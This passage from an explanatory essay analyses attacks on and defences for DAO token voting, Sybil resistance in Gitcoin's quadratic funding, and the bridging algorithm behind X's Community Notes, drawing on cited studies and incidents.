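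He can also cut his costs. If he resells the tokens at half the price, he loses only 800,000 dollars. If he borrows them for a week at 10 per cent a year, he pays about 3,100 dollars in interest, although the lender will want collateral.

Buying only the votes, and leaving the tokens with their owners, could be cheaper still. Suppose a holder with 1,000 tokens would lose 2,000 dollars if the attack succeeded. If she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that her votes will decide the result, selling them costs her an expected 2 dollars. The attacker could buy 801,000 votes from 801 such holders for a little over 1,600 dollars, although the attack would cost those holders 1.6 million dollars. This is Olson's problem of large groups again, except that each member sells her votes instead of just failing to contribute to the defence.

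Real attacks are harder than this, partly because buying so many tokens drives up their price. In all 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, fewer tokens were for sale on Uniswap, a large decentralised exchange, than holders had delegated for voting. They could not count the tokens available on centralised exchanges. Many treasuries also consist largely of the DAO's own tokens, which a theft would devalue. The treasury of ENS, which manages names for Ethereum addresses, was worth two and a half times as much as its delegated tokens, but only a tenth as much excluding the DAO's own tokens. Ampleforth's treasury was worth five times as much as its delegated tokens even with that exclusion.

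Low turnout makes attacks easier. On average, only about 5 per cent of all tokens took part in recent votes across these DAOs.

### Borrowed votes at Beanstalk

Beanstalk issued a cryptocurrency that was meant to hold a steady value. Its voting rules had no protection against flash loans, in which someone borrows and repays money within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the blockchain reverses the whole transaction, so the lender doesn't need collateral.

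On 17 April 2022 an attacker used a flash loan of about 1 billion dollars to obtain two thirds of Beanstalk's votes. An emergency function allowed a majority of that size to carry out a proposal immediately. The attacker presented the proposal as a donation to Ukraine, but it emptied the treasury. The attack did about 182 million dollars in damage, and the attacker made a profit of about 76 million.

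The attacker needed the votes only for an instant and bore none of the token holders' losses. A delay between the proposal and the vote prevents this attack, because a flash loan must be repaid within a single transaction.

### Bought votes at Compound

Compound, a lending platform, had such a delay, and in July 2024 buyers avoided it by acquiring tokens in advance. The proposal they supported would have moved part of Compound's treasury into an investment vault set up by the group behind the proposal. Pahari and colleagues traced the votes to 29 accounts, which had received more than 560,000 tokens from four exchanges over the previous four months. The buyers borrowed another 118,000 from Compound itself. Other members suspected that they held about 325,000 tokens, less than half the true number.

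Two earlier versions of the proposal had failed, and fewer people voted against each new one. On the third attempt, the buyers held back most of their votes until the last 34 minutes, when they cast 563,591 of the 682,191 votes in favour. The proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes, and opponents who had thought it was losing had no time to respond.

The group withdrew the proposal after negotiations, before the money moved. Compound's members then gave a guardian the power to cancel proposals.

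The winning votes came to less than 7 per cent of Compound's 10 million tokens. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025, since updated with prices from March 2026) values the whole supply at 186 million dollars, so that many tokens would cost roughly 13 million. Unlike Beanstalk's attacker, the Compound buyers mostly owned their tokens and stood to lose if the price fell. They also followed the published rules, so the code had no basis for treating their votes differently from anyone else's.

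### Rented votes at Arbitrum

Arbitrum is a network that processes transactions more cheaply than Ethereum. In 2025 its DAO elected a committee to oversee its operations, and a buyer paid 5 ether, about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes in the election, although the tokens behind those votes were worth about $6.5 million. The Arbitrum Foundation reported the purchase on the DAO's forum in *DAO Discussion* and said it knew of no earlier open sale of this kind or size in any DAO.

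The seller was LobbyFi, a marketplace to which token holders delegate their votes in return for a share of the proceeds. Colebrander and Nave, in *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance*, describe how it works. A buyer can pay a fixed price for the whole block of votes, or rival sides can bid for it in an auction. When a proposal has a clear beneficiary, LobbyFi generally charges about 1 per cent of the expected gain. It charged more for the committee seat: 5 ether, when it valued the seat's pay and bonuses at 66 ether. In an earlier vote, it sold about 20 million votes for 0.0652 ether, roughly 130 dollars at the same exchange rate.

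The purchase did not win the seat. The candidate who benefited said he had not asked for the votes. Because the sale was public, other delegates could respond by moving their votes to his rivals. Delegates held about 320 million votes in March 2025, according to Dune's *Arbitrum DAO*, so LobbyFi's block was around 6 per cent of the total, enough to swing a close election but not to control the organisation.

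One account supplied 98 per cent of LobbyFi's Arbitrum votes, and so almost all of the block. The sale therefore shows that a single large holder may also value votes at a tiny fraction of the price of the tokens. It doesn't fit the explanation that many small holders each think their votes are worthless.

LobbyFi's team chooses which votes to sell and sets the prices. If the team considers a proposal harmful, it can withhold the votes from sale and cast them against the proposal. For now, the team's decisions determine how dangerous the market is, and Arbitrum's members had no role in choosing the team.

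### What stopped the attacks

Feichtinger and colleagues collected 28 incidents that show the variety of attacks on DAOs. In 14 of them, the attacker acquired or already had a large number of tokens. Nine exploited voters or the websites they used, nine exploited flaws in the code, and four involved bribery (some incidents belong to several groups). At Tornado Cash, a service for making payments private, an attacker copied a proposal that members had already approved and added a function that let him replace its code after the vote. Members approved the altered copy, and he used the new code to withdraw tokens. Professional auditors look mainly for programming errors, so they tend to miss attacks that rely on money or inattention.

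Pahari and colleagues reanalysed the same incidents in July 2026. They classed 16 as governance attacks, meaning that a different voting procedure would have prevented them. Six of these exploited bugs in the voting code, and in the other ten the attacker bought tokens. Five of those ten failed, and in each failed attack a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify the result.

At Venus, most of the votes cast supported a proposal to take control of the treasury. The vote was valid under the DAO's own rules, but the guardian cancelled the proposal. DAOs were supposed to have the advantage that no official could block a valid vote, but in this case the guardian's power to do so protected the treasury.

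In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, the first well-known decentralised autonomous organisation, and took about 50 million dollars' worth of ether. Most of Ethereum's community switched to a version of the ledger that reversed the theft, even though the code had run exactly as written.

Five failures are too few to show how well vetoes work. DAOs also choose whether to appoint a guardian, and those that do may watch their votes more carefully. At Yuan Finance, the guardian could have stopped an attack but did not.

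Members can sometimes defend themselves without a guardian. Indexed Finance, a dwindling investment project, survived two takeover attempts in November 2023. The first attacker bought tokens and proposed to take control of its remaining funds, but one of the founders warned members, who narrowly outvoted him. The community then proposed to make the funds permanently inaccessible. A day later, a second attacker bought enough tokens to pass his own proposal. He could not defeat the community's proposal, because voting on it had begun before he bought his tokens, and it would take effect before his. Neither side wanted to destroy the money, so they negotiated, and he withdrew in return for about 10,000 dollars. The DAO then gave control of the funds to a group of former contributors. Feichtinger and colleagues attribute its survival to luck and unorthodox tactics.

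### Defences and the power they create

Each of the main defences makes one kind of attack harder, and most of them also give somebody new influence over the outcome.

| Defence | Attack it hinders | What can still succeed | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording votes before voting opens | Flash loans | Tokens acquired in advance | People who rent out votes |
| Extending a vote or allowing only late opposition | Last-minute surges | A majority that votes early | Opponents, if only they can vote at the end |
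| Delay before execution | Surprise changes to a service | Theft that nobody is able to cancel | Members and users who watch closely |
| Locking voters' tokens | Buying, voting and selling at once | Theft worth more than the locked tokens | Intermediaries |
| Veto | Any attack the guardian recognises | Attacks the guardian misses or supports | The guardian |
| Right to leave with a share of the treasury | A majority paying itself | Theft from members who leave too late | Minorities who threaten to leave |

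Recording votes early is meant to stop people from acquiring votes at the last minute, but an Arbitrum member pointed out in the *DAO Discussion* thread that it leaves renting as the only way to do so. Once the program has recorded how many votes each holder has, nobody can gain votes by buying more tokens, but LobbyFi can still sell the votes it already has.

Rules on late voting are easy to adopt, but few DAOs have them. Angle, Origin and Frax extend a vote by two days if it reaches its quorum late, and Lido accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day. Pahari and colleagues think either rule would probably have defeated the Compound proposal. However, Lido's rule lets opponents defeat a popular proposal on the last day, when its supporters can no longer vote for it.

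A delay before execution gives people who use a DAO's services time to withdraw their deposits. It helps token holders less, because they can sell only at the market price after the news. Of the 24 DAOs in the study that vote on the blockchain, nine have no such delay, and the other 15 have delays of one to three days.

Locks require voters to deposit their tokens for a period, so an attacker can't borrow tokens for an instant to vote, or sell them immediately afterwards. Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, found that none of the DAOs using locks had suffered an attack by purchase. They argue that the risk of holding tokens that lose their value makes such attacks uneconomic. But a lock doesn't protect a treasury worth several times as much as the votes needed to take it. In the example above,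 the attacker's 1.6 million dollars of tokens become worthless and he still gains 18.4 million.

Token locks are meant to stop outsiders from buying a majority of votes, but they have also led holders to pass their votes to intermediary companies. Curve, an exchange, gives the most votes and the largest share of its profits to people who lock their tokens for four years. Many holders instead hand their tokens to Convex, which locks them and gives the holders a substitute token that they can sell at any time. The holders keep most of the profits, and Convex gets the votes. Convex now has 53 per cent of Curve's voting power and 46 per cent of Frax's. A similar intermediary has 57 per cent of Angle's, and another has 65 per cent of Balancer's.

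An exit right would let members who oppose a decision take their share of the treasury before it takes effect. In the example, each of the 10 million tokens is worth 2 dollars of the treasury. If everyone except the attacker leaves, they take 18.4 million dollars with them and he gets 1.6 million, the same as he paid for his tokens. If only half of the other tokens leave in time, he gets 10.8 million and makes a profit of 9.2 million, which comes from the members who stayed. The right therefore protects only members who follow decisions closely enough to leave in time. It also makes long projects hard to fund, since a minority that dislikes an ordinary spending decision can leave with its share of the money.

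Vetoes are the most flexible defence, because a person can recognise a theft that satisfies every rule. But they raise Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardian. Token holders elect Arbitrum's Security Council, which can veto decisions and make emergency changes if nine of its twelve members agree. In the autumn of 2025 the security company blockful stood for a seat and bought votes from LobbyFi for 1.4 ether to show that it could be done. The company said it would resign if it won. Delegates who had kept votes in reserve used them to push it out of the winning places.

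blockful's *Governance Security* estimates that a guaranteed seat on the council would have cost around 30 million tokens, or 8.5 million dollars. One seat does not give control, but four members acting together can block any emergency change. The company also warned that the exchange Binance held over 800 million tokens, enough to vote members off the council and disable the veto. Electing a guardian by token vote leaves it most vulnerable to the attacker with the most tokens, while appointing it some other way reduces that risk but makes it less accountable to the organisation's members.

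Some large DAOs have none of these protections. Pahari and colleagues found that 15 of the 48 have nobody who could stop a malicious proposal. They list seven, including Uniswap and Gitcoin, that share all three weaknesses exploited at Compound: people can vote with newly bought tokens, late votes can decide the result, and no guardian can intervene.

### Who holds the votes

In their study of centralisation, Pahari and colleagues found that the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power in 39 of the 48 DAOs in September 2025. Thirty-six of the DAOs require holders to register before voting. In these, holders had registered an average of 21 per cent of the tokens that were outside the treasury and not reserved for staff or investors, and the share was more than half in only four. Many of the unregistered tokens are on exchanges or deposited with lending services, whose customers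 usually cannot vote with them.

An exchange that voted with its customers' tokens could be very powerful. Binance registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, then reversed this after protests and called it a mistake. Lido doesn't require registration, and Binance holds enough Lido tokens to decide any vote there.

Delegation often concentrates votes further, although it was meant to put idle votes in the hands of active members. At Gitcoin, the ten largest delegates' share of the votes is 19.5 percentage points higher than the share the ten largest voters would have without delegation. Messias and Ide suggest that the websites where people choose delegates contribute to this. Tally, the most popular, ranks candidates by the votes they already have, so those at the top attract more. Messias and Ide also found that delegates' votes frequently didn't match what members wrote on DAO forums. A delegate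 who owns few tokens loses little if he takes a bribe and their price collapses.

A small group can dominate a vote without holding a majority of the tokens. *DAO Decentralization* (Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which half of all tokens take part in a vote and ordinary voters favour the proposal by two to one. Large holders with only 12.6 per cent of all tokens can still defeat it.

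### Secret sales

Spreading votes more widely would make it harder for a few large holders to dominate, but it would make bribery more attractive. Austgen and colleagues proved a version of this in a model where each voter's price depends on how much she stands to lose from the result. As a DAO becomes less concentrated, an attacker can no longer win by bribing a few large holders and has to bribe many voters, many of whom have so little at stake that they will sell their votes cheaply.

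Someone who wants to buy thousands of votes would normally have to trust strangers to vote as promised, and the strangers would have to trust the buyer to pay. Austgen and colleagues built a working prototype of a program, which they call a Dark DAO, that removes the need for this trust and hides the purchase. It runs on processors that keep a program's data hidden even from the owner of the machine. *Liquefaction* (2024) describes a related version, in which the program controls the secret key to a voter's account. The voter can assign the right to sign her vote on a proposal to a buyer's program, and then can't vote on it herself. The program pays her if, and only if, the buyer gets the vote, which looks like any other vote on the blockchain.

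Several members of Arbitrum's forum argued against banning LobbyFi because they could respond to a public sale of votes by moving their own votes, whereas a ban would push sales into private deals that they couldn't see. Their argument is strongest for a DAO whose members are watching and have votes in reserve. It is weaker where hardly anybody votes, because a sale can then decide the result even if everyone can see it.

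A secret ballot doesn't solve the problem of vote buying either. In an ordinary election it discourages bribery because the voter can take the money and vote as she likes, and the buyer can't check how she voted. Arbitrum's committee election kept ballots hidden, and the candidate who benefited from the LobbyFi purchase said he couldn't check that the votes had gone to him. But a Dark DAO casts the vote itself, so the buyer doesn't have to trust the voter.

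Austgen and colleagues did not consider Dark DAOs a current threat in 2023, because voting power was still so concentrated, and Feichtinger and colleagues knew of none operating in 2024. Replacing token votes with one vote per verified person would not rule them out, since verified people could rent out their identity credentials in the same way.

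## Quadratic funding of public goods

Quadratic funding divides a sponsor's money among public projects in a way that is meant to reflect both how many people care about each project and how much they care. Because it counts people, it requires a way to identify them, unlike token voting, which counts money. Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) proposed it in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, and it was soon adopted by Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform for open-source software and similar projects.

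### The rule

Donations alone raise too little for a park or free software, because of the free-rider problem that Olson described. Quadratic funding tops up the donations. If donor i gives cᵢ dollars, the project receives

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

and the sponsor pays the difference between F and the donations. A single donor who gives 100 dollars brings the project (√100)² = 100 dollars, so the sponsor adds nothing. Four donors who give 25 dollars each bring it (5 + 5 + 5 + 5)² = 400. A hundred donors who give 1 dollar each bring it 10,000, of which the sponsor pays 9,900.

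### Why selfish donors fund the right amount

Let Vᵢ(F) be the value of the project to donor i, in dollars, when its funding is F. She chooses her gift to maximise Vᵢ(F) − cᵢ. If S is the sum of all the square roots, so that F = S², a small increase in her gift raises the funding by S/√cᵢ times as much. She keeps giving until the benefit of another dollar equals its cost:

Vᵢ′(F) × S/√cᵢ = 1, and therefore Vᵢ′(F) = √cᵢ/S

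Here Vᵢ′(F) is what one more dollar of funding is worth to her. Adding up the second equation over all donors gives

V₁′(F) + V₂′(F) + … + Vₙ′(F) = 1

Paul Samuelson's condition for efficient funding of a public good is that the last dollar spent should be worth exactly one dollar to everyone combined. Ordinary donations stop much sooner, when the last dollar is worth one dollar to the keenest donor alone.

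Suppose 100 residents each value a project with F dollars of funding at 2√F dollars. An extra dollar of funding is then worth 1/√F to each of them and 100/√F to all of them, so the efficient level of funding is 10,000 dollars. With ordinary donations, nobody has a reason to give once the project has 1 dollar. Under quadratic funding, each resident gives 1 dollar and the match brings the total to 10,000 dollars. Each resident receives only a hundredth of the benefit of extra funding, but the match multiplies her last cent by 100, which exactly offsets her small share.

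In this example, a donor's best gift is 1 dollar whatever the others give. Usually the best gift depends on the other gifts, so quadratic funding is not strategy-proof. The efficient amount is an equilibrium, but donors may have to adjust their gifts several times to reach it.

The proof assumes that each extra dollar of funding adds less benefit than the last, that donors know enough about each other to find the equilibrium, and that each donor cares only about her own benefit, acts alone and gives under one name. It also assumes that someone other than the donors pays the match, however large it is. If the 100 residents had to pay for the match through equal taxes and took those taxes into account, they would give less, and the project would get only about 2,500 dollars.

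For a sponsor with limited money, Buterin and colleagues suggest a mixture, in which a fraction α of the funding follows the formula and the rest follows the plain sum of donations. With α = 0.1, the residents' project would get about 119 dollars, far less than 10,000 but much more than 1. Gitcoin instead fixes the pool before each round. Its program calculates a match for every project, then scales all the matches to add up to the pool, so any increase in one project's match comes out of the others'.

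### A hundred accounts, or a hundred friends

A fraudster who splits 100 dollars over 100 accounts and gives it all to his own project receives 10,000 dollars under the full formula. A smaller match reduces the profit but does not eliminate it. Buterin and colleagues calculate that fraud needs at least 1/α accounts to be profitable, or ten when α is 0.1, but they leave out the unmatched part of their formula. When that part is included, two accounts are enough to make a profit. *Pairwise coordination subsidies*, a later proposal by Buterin, points out that two people who each put a large sum into a fake project and share the proceeds collect a subsidy that grows with the sum.

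A fixed pool limits how much a fraudster can steal, but the stolen money comes out of other projects' funding. If an honest project with 100 one-dollar donors competes with the fraudster for a pool of 10,000 dollars, each gets half.

Checking identities would stop the fraudster, but not 100 real people who each list a project and give 1 dollar to each of the 100 projects. Each person pays 100 dollars, and each project receives 10,000, the same amount the fraudster got. Ben and Carla also beat the footbridge tax by acting as a group, which incentive compatibility doesn't prevent.

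A member of such a group can keep her 100 dollars and still collect what the others give. Buterin and colleagues give the example of a cartel of 100 people who each contribute 1,000 dollars, with α at 0.1, and divide the 1,000,000 dollars that comes back. A member who contributes nothing saves 1,000 dollars, while her share falls only from 10,000 dollars to 9,801. They conclude that cartels will tend to fall apart unless members can monitor and punish each other. This offers some protection against cartels of strangers, but much less against cartels of friends or where a public blockchain records who gave what.

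Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that quadratic funding overspends when donors care about each other, even if nobody intends fraud. Suppose each of the 100 residents cares as much about the other 99 together as about herself. Each then gives 4 dollars, and the project receives 40,000 dollars. That is also what the project is worth to the residents, so the entire net benefit of 10,000 dollars is lost.

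### Money or identity

Any rule that gives an account's second dollar less weight than its first rewards people for moving the second dollar to a new account. Counting every dollar equally removes this incentive, but it gives a donor with a thousand times the money a thousand times the influence. A designer can therefore either accept that richer donors have more influence, or favour small accounts and find a way to verify that each belongs to a different person.

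*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) quantifies the effect of the second choice by replaying token votes as if influence grew with the square root of a holding. At Uniswap, an attacker could have matched the honest voters by spreading $74,900 across many wallets, about 1/4,000 of what it would have cost if every token counted equally. The same sum in one wallet would have bought less than 0.5% of the votes he needed. The replay assumes that honest voters don't react to the attack, but even if they reacted strongly, the attack would still cost much less than it would if every token counted equally.

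### Counting fake accounts at Gitcoin

Companies and foundations supply Gitcoin's matching pools. Gitcoin reported that in its ninth round more than 12,000 people gave over $1.3 million and the pool added $500,000. The number of suspicious accounts grew along with the sums. Gitcoin asked reviewers to judge random samples of accounts, used the results to estimate the share of fakes, and trained software to find the rest. According to *Sybil Report on Gitcoin Grants Rounds 11* (Bernardineli, 2021), the most useful signals in 2021 were clusters of accounts sharing an internet address and the date a donor joined GitHub, a code-sharing site.

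The figures below come from Gitcoin's *GR14 Governance Brief* and *GR15 Fraud Report* and cover 2021 and 2022. Removed accounts could still donate, but their donations no longer received matching funds.

| Round | Donors | Estimated share of fake accounts (95% interval) | Share of accounts removed | Their share of donated money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 16,597 | 6.4% (3.6–9.3) | 5.1% | – |
| 12 | 27,260 | 16.4% (14.5–18.3) | 29.7% | 22.1% |
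| 13 | 16,651 | 14.1% (12.8–15.4) | 12.4% | 4.7% |
| 14 | 44,736 | 22.1% (19.1–25.1) | 35.9% | 19.4% |
| 15 | 39,758 | – | 23.1% | 17.2% |

These estimates depend on the judgment of the reviewers, who could not be certain who owned an account. The software was even less reliable. Before round 14, Gitcoin cut the number of human reviews from 12,000 to 3,000 to save money. The software then removed 16,073 accounts, although the reviewers' sample implied that there were about 9,900 fakes. About 6,000 of the removed accounts, and perhaps more, would have passed a human review.

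The share of fake accounts does not measure how much money was stolen. Bernardineli put the loss in round 11 at 0.61 per cent of the funding. Many of the accounts in round 14 belonged to people who hoped that projects would later give free tokens to their donors, and who donated from several accounts to collect more than once. They distorted the match unintentionally. Other cases look more deliberate. In round 15, investigators found a ring of 33 projects with about 250,000 dollars in matches. When the suspect accounts in that round were removed, 26 projects lost more than 1,000 dollars each and 68 gained more than 1,000 each, which fits Gitcoin's view that a few cheats were taking money from many others.

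### Scoring identities

Gitcoin also gave more weight to donors who could show that they were real people. It counted a donor with no proof at 50 per cent, and one who linked enough outside accounts and identity services at up to 150 per cent.

These checks take time and require honest people to give up some privacy, and many don't complete them. Gitcoin's fraud team imagined 100 accounts, of which 20 are fake. If 20 real people complete all the checks and another 20 complete some, the checks may keep out every fake, but they also keep out 40 real people. A system that admitted everyone and then removed 15 suspects might wrongly remove two real people and miss seven fakes. The team made up these numbers and had a stake in the comparison because it ran the detection system, but the checks do keep out real people.

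A later method requires no action from the donor. Human Passport, the company behind the identity score, compares the past transactions of a donor's wallet with those of known people and known fakes, and gives the wallet a score from 0 to 100. This puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a wallet with little history may earn no match for the projects its owner supports, even if the owner is a real person.

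### Discounting people who give alike

The other repairs are based on patterns of giving. The match in the basic formula is a sum over pairs of donors, with each pair adding 2√(cᵢcⱼ). A hundred one-dollar donors form 4,950 pairs, each adding 2 dollars, which gives the 9,900-dollar match. Buterin's pairwise proposal reduces the amount a pair adds the more the two give to the same projects, so that no two people can draw unlimited matching money. Gitcoin used it for the official results of round 7. A reader objected in *Pairwise coordination subsidies* that people who had never met but all cared about climate change would look coordinated, and that their gifts would draw less and less matching money.

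Miller and colleagues designed a stronger discount, which Gitcoin began to use in late 2023. The donors to each project form a group, and a donor's weight in a group is the share of her money that she gave to that project. To compute a project's match, the program takes each pair of groups and calculates two sums: the weighted gifts to the project from donors in the first group but not the second, and those from donors in the second but not the first. It multiplies the two sums and takes the square root. The match is the sum of these square roots over all pairs, with each pair counted twice.

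If 100 people each give a project 1 dollar, the basic formula gives a match of 9,900 dollars before scaling. Under the discount, the match also depends on which other projects they give to.

| What each donor does with another dollar | Match before scaling |
|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0 |
| Gives it to one other project, the same for all | 0 |
| Gives it to one of two other projects, 50 donors to each | 50 |
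| Gives it to one of ten other projects, 10 donors to each | 450 |
| Gives it to a project that no other donor in the table's row supports | 4,950 |

Both attacks now fail. A hundred accounts that give only to their owner's project earn nothing, and neither do 100 friends who all support the same 100 projects. But a fraudster can imitate the last row by having each fake account give a second dollar to a different project. A second gift of 1 cent wouldn't help him much, because it would carry so little weight that the match would be about 98 dollars. He has to spend real money on other people's projects, and he will if the pool is large enough. Joel_m and umarkhaneth accept in *Our Sybil Resistance Strategy for GG20* that no version of quadratic funding can detect every fake from donations alone, which is why Gitcoin combines the discount with identity scores. Gitcoin's *Passport’s Model Based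 Detection* estimates that the two together made the distribution of money 20 per cent more effective, though it is unclear what that percentage measures.

The discount rewards support from people who otherwise give differently, much as the social network X requires agreement between opposed groups before it shows a note on a post. The program treats an honest community that gives together the same way as the fraudster's accounts. If everyone who relies on a small piece of software donates to it and to nothing else, the project is in the table's first row.

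In 2025, the co-founder of Recon, a software project, complained that it ranked fifth by donations and 13th by number of donors, but only 28th by match. The organisers replied in Giveth's *GG24 OSS Quadratic Funding Results* (2025) that only nine of its donations, worth about 150 dollars, had met the identity and minimum-size rules, and that four of those nine came from people who had given to no other project. A volunteer round manager interviewed by Miller and colleagues described a related problem, saying that donors who had watched projects deliver and independently agreed on which were best had less influence on matching because they agreed.

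Four of the eight managers interviewed worried that the discount gave people less reason to take part, but all eight thought it divided the money better than the basic formula, which six had criticised for rewarding popularity or marketing. Of 38 rounds after the discount's introduction, 32 used it alone or blended with the basic formula. One of the three researchers worked part-time at Gitcoin during part of the project. The researchers' simulations also favour the discount, but these model a single project with an unlimited pool and no fake accounts, so they provide little evidence of how well it divides a limited pool under attack.

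### Gitcoin in 2025 and 2026

Quadratic funding was Gitcoin's only method until April 2025. That month, Gitcoin ran a round with about 1.3 million dollars in matching funds, and part of the programme rewarded projects for work they had already done, according to Gitcoin (2026). Donors gave 95,278 dollars.

The next programme, which opened in October 2025, had about 1.8 million dollars and used six methods. Gitcoin had closed its own grants software in May, so Giveth, another crowdfunding platform, ran the two standard quadratic rounds. These rounds had 300,000 dollars to distribute and drew 36,657 dollars from about 1,286 donors. Both used identity scores, a minimum gift, the discount for similar giving and a cap on each project's match.

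In the larger round, ten projects each reached the matching cap of 10,000 dollars and together received half the pool. One had 604 donors and another had about 29, but both received the same match. The project with 604 donors was Human Passport, which also supplied a score used to help decide which donors counted. This gave it a conflict of interest, though nothing suggests that it abused its position.

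A third round used encrypted votes, so that members of a cartel could not easily check on each other. In another programme, people with specialist knowledge regained much of the power that the formula had given to donors. Independent teams designed each part of the programme, and evaluators compared pieces of software. Gitcoin's review concluded that quadratic funding alone was "insufficient" for finding important but less visible infrastructure. *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* reports that one part of the programme, for tools that help communities fund public goods, ran until March 2026. That part had a council of nine to evaluate the work and 60,000 dollars set aside for rewards.

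## Community Notes and agreement across opposed groups

Gitcoin's discount gives less weight to donors who always give to the same projects as each other. The social network X, formerly Twitter, applies a similar idea to corrections through Community Notes, which it started in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, on posts they consider misleading. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and a program uses the ratings to select the notes that everybody sees.

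### Why a majority is not enough

At first a note appeared if at least 84 per cent of its ratings were "helpful". *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written by the team that designed the replacement at Twitter, mentions outside research showing that coordinated groups could abuse this rule. The weakness is hard to avoid when votes are simply counted, because volunteers choose which notes to rate. If one party's supporters make up nine tenths of a note's raters, they can meet the threshold on their own. A higher threshold would stop them only until they recruited more supporters, and it would let an even smaller group block any note it disliked.

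### The model

The new program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

The constant μ is the same for all ratings. The rater term iᵤ is high for people who find most notes helpful, and the note term iₙ is high for notes that most kinds of people find helpful. The last term is the product of a rater factor fᵤ and a note factor fₙ, which raises the prediction when the factors have the same sign and lowers it when they have opposite signs.

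The program adjusts all the numbers together until its predictions come as close as possible to the actual ratings, without any information about who is on the left or the right. People who like the same notes end up with similar factors. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that in practice the rater factor closely follows political leaning, with negative values for the left and positive values for the right.

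The program also penalises large values, and in the 2022 version the penalty is five times as heavy on the constant, the rater terms and the note terms as on the factors. If a shared viewpoint can explain why people liked a note, the program therefore attributes most of their approval to the product of the factors. The note term rises mainly with approval that the viewpoint can't explain.

A note appears under the post if its term is at least 0.40. The program labels the note "unhelpful" if the term is −0.08 or lower, and "needs more ratings" if it falls in between, which keeps the note hidden from ordinary users. Wojcik and colleagues chose a strict rule because they considered showing a bad note worse than missing a good one. The program now also requires the note factor to lie between −0.5 and 0.5, according to *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu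 and colleagues, 2025).

### One partisan note and one moderate note

Suppose a right-wing politician posts that a tax bill will cost every family $5,000 a year. The post attracts 900 raters from the left, each with a factor of −1, and 100 from the right, each with a factor of +1. The general constant is 0.2 and all the rater terms are zero.

The first note calls the politician a liar. Everyone on the left rates it helpful and everyone on the right rates it unhelpful. The second note links to an official estimate of 500 dollars. On each side, 60 per cent of raters rate it helpful and 40 per cent somewhat helpful, for an average rating of 0.8.

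| | First note | Second note |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating on the left | 1 | 0.8 |
| Average rating on the right | 0 | 0.8 |
| Share of all ratings that are "helpful" | 90% | 60% |
| Note factor | −0.5 | 0 |
| Note term | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Shown under the old 84 per cent rule | yes | no |
| Shown under the new rule | no | yes |

For the first note, the formula gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for raters on the left and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for raters on the right, which matches the ratings exactly. No other note term and factor would match them, however many raters each side has, so another 9,000 raters from the left could not raise the score. These figures leave out the penalties, which lower the two note terms to about 0.24 and 0.43, still on opposite sides of the threshold.

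If nobody on the right had rated the first note, the ratings alone could not show whether it was partisan or simply good. The penalties would then determine the result, putting most of the left's approval into the product and leaving a note term of about 0.13.

A faction therefore has to persuade some of its usual opponents. Fake accounts like those that troubled Gitcoin do not help it if they all rate with one side.

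### What the rule gives up

If the first note had been polite and accurate, and the right had rejected it only because it embarrassed their candidate, the ratings would be the same and the note would stay hidden. Mündges (2026), in *Community Notes Alone Won't Beat Disinformation*, argues that the rule lets partisans "hold facts hostage", and that notes are least likely to appear on the polarised topics where readers most need them. He writes on behalf of professional fact-checkers, whom these systems sometimes replace, but the way notes are scored supports his argument.

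If raters on the left and right share a false belief, they may approve a note that repeats it and reject a note that corrects it. The note term measures approval, and it tracks accuracy only to the extent that people who disagree about politics can recognise a good source.

The program is also limited to one factor, so it can represent only one divide. Wojcik and colleagues tried a second factor in 2022, but it barely improved the predictions. Meta, which has adopted the same approach, asked its Oversight Board for advice on using it abroad. The Board warned that the program will find whichever divide best explains the ratings, which could be support for a popular footballer (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*).

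On any divide that the factor misses, the majority still decides which notes appear. Suppose a country is split by party and by religion, the factor captures only party, and 80 per cent of each party's raters belong to the larger religion. If all the raters in the larger religion approve a note that everyone in the smaller religion rejects, its average rating is 0.8 in both parties. The program gives it the same score as the second note above and shows it.

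### Few notes, and late

By late January 2025, volunteers had written 1.85 million notes on X and rated them 126.9 million times. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 60 per cent of the ratings were "helpful", but only 7.9 per cent of the notes had helpful status. The program had labelled 4.0 per cent unhelpful and left 88.1 per cent undecided.

Disagreement only partly explains why notes fail to appear. Many fail because so few people rate them. A note effectively needs at least ten ratings to appear, and *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) found that 54 per cent of undecided notes had fewer in data from June 2026.

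Simulations by Truong and colleagues also suggest that sparse ratings make the program much worse at identifying helpful notes. When every simulated rater rated every note, the program missed 1.3 per cent of the helpful notes. When ratings were as sparse as they are on X, it missed more than 40 per cent under every set of conditions tested, even though all the raters were honest. If the notes were highly polarised, almost 80 per cent of those it published were unhelpful. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions about how people rate, and the 80 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with studies of the accuracy of real notes.

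The notes that do appear usually arrive after most of a post's readers have seen it. Truong and colleagues cite an average delay of 26 hours, and The Decoder's *Meta's own supervisory body warns that Community Notes are no match* mentions another analysis that put it at 65.7 hours.

### Effects on readers

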